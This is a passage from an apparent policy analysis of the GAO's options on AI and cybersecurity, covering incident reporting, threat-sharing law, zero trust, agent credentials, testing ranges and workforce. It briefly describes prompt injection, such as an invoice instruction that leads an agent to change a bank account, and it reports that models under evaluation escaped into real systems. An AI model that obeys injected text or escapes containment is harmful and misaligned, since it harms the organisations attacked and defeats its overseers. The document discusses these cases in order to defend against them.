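A narrower certificate that covers the limits around the model could be possible sooner. A certifier could check, for example, whether the model can send commands to a pump, whether the hourly cap on automatic actions works, and whether the fallback takes over when the model stops responding. Conventional software can enforce these limits, so testers already know how to check them. The model could still misjudge an alert, but the buyer would have some assurance about how much damage the mistake could do.

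## Options on guidance, information sharing, research and workforce

The GAO's other nine options concern the conditions in which defenders work, such as reporting rules, legal protections, research and staffing. Federal bodies have begun work on several of them, but staff shortages, missed deadlines and a dispute in the Senate have slowed that work. One option, building more places to test AI, carries a risk because models from several developers reached real systems during security tests in 2026. Judging by their titles, none of the 16 options would limit the release of capable models, though some members of Congress want such limits.

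### One attack, four reports

A company that suffers a cyberattack may have to report it to several agencies with different forms, deadlines and definitions. One of the GAO's options is to harmonize these requirements. *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026) reported in September that representatives of three critical infrastructure sectors told the GAO that conflicting and redundant rules made their jobs much harder.

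Suppose a publicly traded hospital company discovers on Monday, March 1, 2027, that an attacker has locked its systems and copied patient records, many of them from Texas. That Friday, it decides that the attack is material, meaning important to investors. The table assumes that a pending federal reporting rule is in force by then and covers the company.

| Who gets the report | Deadline | Date | Main interest |
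|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes the attack occurred | March 4 | How the attack worked, so that CISA can warn others |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Four business days after the company decides the attack is material | March 11 | The effect on the business |
| Texas attorney general | 30 days after the company establishes the breach | March 31 | The Texans affected |
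| Department of Health and Human Services | 60 days after discovery | April 30 | The patients whose records got out |

If a company writes four reports that take 20 hours each, and 14 hours of each go into the same basic facts, it spends 80 hours in total. Writing the shared facts once would cut that to 38. The hours saved early matter most, because the people who understand the attack are also trying to stop it.

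The main objection to harmonizing is that the agencies need different information at different times. If all four used CISA's deadline, the company would have to count the affected patients within three days, before it had finished investigating. Under the health department's deadline, CISA could learn of the attack two months late. A common form and common definitions, with staggered deadlines, would avoid both problems but save less work than a single report.

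The pending rule would implement the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. CISA proposed it in April 2024, missed an October 2025 deadline for finishing it and sent it to the White House on October 1, 2026 (Mascellino 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). It was still there in late November. Besides the 72-hour deadline, the rule would give companies 24 hours to report a ransom payment. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Many commenters wanted the rule to cover fewer organizations and fit better with other federal rules.

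The 2022 law partly addresses duplicate reporting. A company can skip the CISA report if CISA has an agreement with another federal agency and the company gives that agency substantially similar information in a similar time frame. This would probably not help the hospital company, because its health department report comes much later and its stock market filing contains different information. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

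Incident reports in a common format could also help measure AI's role in attacks, since the recent official warnings included no counts. On November 9, CISA introduced a more detailed incident report form. It now covers whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, and uses a standard catalog to describe what the attacker did. If many companies used the form, CISA could at least see whether certain techniques were spreading. A question about AI would be less reliable, because victims often can't tell whether an attacker used it.

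### Threat information and an expiring law

When the water utility in the earlier examples discovers the fake payroll page, it can send the page's address to other utilities so they can block it. The address is an indicator, a technical sign that an attack is coming, under way or over. Other indicators include activity by a known threat actor and new attack techniques.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share cyber threat indicators with one another and with the government. A federal program passes them between computers automatically, so a member's security equipment can act on a warning without anyone retyping it. Most of what the program distributes comes from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

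The law appeals to companies mainly because it gives them legal protection. If the utility mistakenly lists a local firm's website as malicious and others block it, the firm might sue. The law shields companies from liability for sharing that follows its rules. It also protects competitors from antitrust claims when they exchange threat information, and exempts the information companies share from federal and state disclosure requirements. In return, companies must remove personal information before sharing. Recent inspector general reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the law.

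These protections have lapsed twice, for six weeks from October 1, 2025, and for three days from January 31, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The current extension ends on December 11, 2026. On December 8, House lawmakers introduced a stopgap spending bill that would extend them again, according to Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026). The bill would fund the government through March 19.

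The Trump administration and 35 business groups support a longer renewal. The House version of the annual defense bill would renew the law for ten years, but the Senate version would not. According to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026), Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, will accept a long renewal only if it stops CISA from doing things he considers a threat to free speech. The Biden administration denied that the agency's work against disinformation had limited free speech. Paul is leaving the chair, and Democrats will control the committee next year, which could end the standoff.

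It is unclear how much the uncertainty has reduced sharing. The business groups say that the speed of sharing depends on the law's "legal certainty". But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that little had changed without a long-term extension, Bureaucracy Times reported. The Congressional Research Service warns that if the law ends, companies may share less and the market for outside security services may even collapse. The law's two short lapses are a weak test of that warning, because companies had good reason to expect a renewal and little time to dismantle their arrangements.

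A longer renewal would also leave open what companies should share about AI, which the law doesn't specifically mention. The existing definitions probably cover an AI-written phishing page, since it is still a malicious website. They may fit less well for a sentence that tricks security assistants into closing alerts, or a record of how a commercial model behaved during an attack. Congress could add such cases, or use more general wording that would not need an update for each new technology.

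AI may also make some indicators less useful. An attacker who sends 1,000 companies to the same fake page loses much of the campaign once the first victim shares the page's address. If AI makes it easy to create a separate page for each company, sharing one address protects nobody else. Information about the attacker's methods stays useful longer, but people usually have to interpret it. The National Academies suggests that AI could help by combining threat reports automatically and allowing organizations to share more of them.

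Congress could go further and require cloud providers, security companies or critical infrastructure operators to share threat information. A requirement would bring in companies whose lawyers now advise against sharing, but those companies might send large amounts of low-value data just to comply. Incident reports don't replace this sharing because they go only from the victim to the government after an attack, while threat indicators can pass among all participants before the next one.

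### Closing the privacy gaps

The GAO's privacy option under this goal covers the rules, while a separate option covers having a senior official apply them. In its earlier review of federal AI guidance, the GAO convened experts who discussed how AI use could reveal personal information in raw data, according to HSToday. The GAO also found that agencies don't always have the tools and resources to protect privacy when they use AI. OMB could respond with detailed instructions on, for example, how long agencies may keep the logs they give to a model, or how to test whether the model repeats personal details from those logs.

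It is difficult to share threat information quickly without exposing personal details. The fake payroll email contains the clerk's name, but other utilities need only the link and the wording. An AI tool could remove names from thousands of such emails. But if it caught 99 percent of the names, 1,000 emails with one name each would still reveal about ten people. Staff could check every email by hand, but then the warning might arrive too late to help.

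Stricter privacy rules may also remove evidence, such as the account names an investigator needs to find out which accounts an intruder used. Agencies could keep the names in a separate, restricted file and give the AI tool codes instead. This would preserve the evidence but add another system to protect, and the guidance would have to specify who may match the codes to the names.

### Basic practices and zero trust

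Most of the AI-assisted attacks described earlier relied on weaknesses that ordinary good practice would have removed, which strongly supports the GAO's option on fundamental cybersecurity practices. The harder part is getting organizations to adopt those practices.

One federal effort is zero trust, an approach in which computers verify every request for access, including requests from inside the network. On an older network, the water utility's file server might accept any request from a computer in the building. Under zero trust, the server checks who is asking, which device they are using and whether they may open that particular file. An attacker with the billing clerk's password but an unfamiliar laptop would fail the device check. An attacker who had taken over the clerk's own computer might pass the identity and device checks, but would reach only the files the clerk may open.

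Two days before the AI study, GAO released *Cybersecurity*, a review of zero trust plans at 22 civilian agencies. Almost all had fully developed plans. But as of August 2026, only five had addressed all the federal guidance GAO selected, which includes identifying the people, devices and other assets on agency-wide systems. Officials at the other 17 said the reasons included limited staffing and funding.

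This finding is about plans, so it doesn't show that the five agencies are secure or that the 17 have made little progress. Agencies can keep installing zero trust systems while their plans have gaps. Still, an agency that doesn't know which devices it has can't check every request from them. The gaps also make it harder for managers to put money and staff where they are most needed.

CISA can require agencies to take some basic security measures faster. In June 2026, it ordered civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days, according to Bureaucracy Times. In the earlier example, where an exploit exists one day after the patch, an agency that meets a three-day deadline is exposed for two days instead of 29. But faster patching increases the risk of outages, as the November failures suggested.

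Such orders don't bind private companies or local utilities. The main objection to more guidance is that it would do little for a utility that already knows it should replace an old server but can't afford to. Requirements without funding could delay the replacement further if the utility has to spend money on paperwork. CSIS wants Congress to help pay for security in the most vulnerable sectors.

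### Research on safe adoption and agent identity

The GAO lists two options for research on AI tools. One is to expand research that would let organizations safely adopt AI for security. The UK is already planning some of this work. Martin reported that the NCSC said in September it would soon publish a research agenda on AI for cyber defense as part of its Cyber Shield project. The most urgent problem is making automatic actions safe on live networks. Researchers could study how often an agent disconnects the wrong machine, whether it detects the mistake, and how quickly it can undo it.

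New models may appear before such research ends, so a measured error rate can be out of date by the time anyone reads it. Research on the systems around the model should stay useful longer. For example, a reliable method for undoing a firewall change will work whichever model made the change. Another objection is that AI companies could pay for this research themselves, since they profit when customers trust their products. But they have less reason to study old equipment at small utilities, or to publish results that make their products look bad.

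The other option is research on agent identity management, the practice of establishing which agent is making a request, whom it acts for and what it may do. Many agents now work through the account of the employee who started them, or with a key that several programs share. If something goes wrong, the log may contain only the employee's name. The agent may also be able to do everything the employee can, even if its task requires much less access.

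If the billing clerk asked an agent to check the March invoices, a better system would give the agent a temporary credential that names them both, allows the agent only to read invoices and expires after an hour. The invoice system would check the credential at every request. If the agent passed part of the work to a second agent, that agent would get a new credential with the same permissions or fewer. The log would then record which agent did what, and for whom.

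Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage from prompt injection. If a hidden instruction in an invoice leads an agent with read-only access to try to change a supplier's bank account, the system refuses. But if the agent's task is to update bank accounts, its credential allows the fraudulent change, because identity management can verify which agent made a request but not whether the agent understood its task.

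In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on applying existing identity standards to software and AI agents, and asked the public for comments. Reusing these standards would spare organizations from replacing their login systems, but could leave out problems specific to agents, such as how to describe a task like "sort out the late payments" as a list of permissions.

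The number of agents is an obstacle too. If a company's 500 employees each start 20 agent tasks a day, it needs 10,000 temporary credentials daily. People can't approve that many one by one, so software has to issue them. That software becomes a valuable target, because anyone who controls it can create an agent with whatever permissions they like.

### Test environments that need containment

The GAO also suggests expanding AI testing environments, which would help with the shortage of good tests described earlier. For example, a government laboratory could build a model of a water utility, with old control equipment and a team of defenders, and let many utilities and vendors use it, since few utilities could pay for one alone.

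Good test environments are expensive and may not stay difficult for long. The UK's Zero Energy range took months to build, and two models have already solved it. Builders would have to update their ranges regularly and keep some details secret so that developers can't train models on them. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a test was fair.

The tests can also endanger others. In the summer 2026 incidents that Martin reported, models under evaluation got into real systems. An evaluation should reveal what a model can do before it can do harm, but a test in which the model gets into someone else's computer is an attack on an organization that never agreed to take part.

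Rare failures become more likely as testers run more tests. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of reaching a real system in each run, there is a 63 percent chance of at least one such incident in 1,000 independent runs. Expanding testing would also lead more organizations to run capable models, sometimes with safeguards switched off.

Any expansion of testing should therefore include containment. The safest arrangement is a network with no route to the internet and no credentials that work elsewhere. Monitoring software that the model can't access should watch for unexpected connections and stop the test if it detects one. Cutting off the internet makes tests less realistic, because attackers and defenders both use it to look up information and download software. Testers can copy the material they expect a model to need onto the network, but a model that fails because a file is missing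 may look less capable than it is.

Policymakers could require such measures as a condition of public funding. They could also ask testers to report any escape to a central body so that other laboratories can fix the same weakness. The burden would fall mainly on universities and small companies, which may have good ideas for tests but no staff to run a sealed network.

### Keeping old skills and adding new ones

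The GAO's two workforce options are to sustain skills in current cybersecurity practices and to strengthen AI expertise. They depend on each other, because someone who can't investigate an alert by hand will struggle to notice when an AI tool is wrong.

In 2025, the GAO reported that 23 agencies had counted about 64,000 federal employees in cybersecurity jobs, but warned that the data were incomplete and unreliable. The count also predates the staff cuts of 2025, when CISA lost about a third of its workforce. By September 2026, CISA was close to filling hundreds of critical vacancies, according to Geller (2026). Training courses can't make up for a shortage of people, because staff have to leave their normal work to attend.

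Some evidence from medicine suggests that people lose skills when they rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before. The study was not a randomized experiment, so other changes may explain part of the decline, and reading security logs is a different skill. But a security team could easily have the same problem without noticing, because it rarely learns which attacks it missed.

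Regular practice without AI is a simple remedy. If each of the 12 analysts in the earlier example spent one working day a month on manual triage, the organization would give up a little over half of one analyst's time, or about $69,000 a year at the salary used before. In return, it would have a trained team when its AI tool fails. Some manual skills will eventually stop being useful, but an organization can limit the waste by practicing only the tasks its fallback plan requires, such as isolating a server by hand.

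Beginner analysts usually learn by working through routine alerts, which are also the easiest to automate. An organization that leaves all of these alerts to AI saves money at first, but in a few years it may have nobody to replace its senior investigators. To avoid this, it could let beginners judge a sample of alerts before they see the AI's answer, which would also provide a check on the tool.

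To add AI expertise, an agency could hire specialists or train its existing staff. Specialists are expensive and may know little about the agency's network. Security staff already know the network, but what they learn about a particular product soon becomes outdated, and some will leave for better-paid jobs. Training on lasting skills is therefore a better use of money. These skills include designing a test with realistic cases, limiting what an AI tool can do, and recognizing when its explanation doesn't match the evidence.

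### Limits on releasing capable models

All 16 options would help defenders or control the tools they use. The one with "restrict" in its title limits only how organizations use AI. Judging by their titles, none of the options would prevent a software developer from releasing a model that is excellent at breaking into networks.

Governments could slow the spread of such models by controlling who can use them, restricting exports of AI hardware, or limiting how developers distribute them. The National Academies thinks these measures may give defenders more time but are "unlikely to be durable", because technology spreads quickly around the world. Open models are estimated to trail the best commercial ones by four to six months, so restricting one company's model might delay attackers' access to similar abilities by about that long.

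Restricting access to an AI model can be worthwhile even if it delays attackers by only a few months. During Project Glasswing, selected defenders found and fixed flaws before attackers had a comparable model. But the restriction also kept the model from everyone outside the project, including small organizations that might have used it to protect themselves. A restriction helps most when defenders use the time to fix software that many people depend on, and those people install the fixes.

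A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a federal evaluation program before deploying them. The program would look for dangers such as threats to critical infrastructure and adversaries' use of models as weapons. The senators argue that companies have rushed products to market with too little testing, and that the public should not have to rely on companies to judge whether their own models are safe.

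This argument is stronger for models that anyone can download. A company can add safeguards to a commercial service after release or cut off a customer who misuses it, but it can't recall copies of a model that are already on other people's computers, so any effective check has to happen before release. However, a US law would not bind foreign developers who publish their models elsewhere, and federal evaluators still lack accepted tests of AI's hacking abilities.
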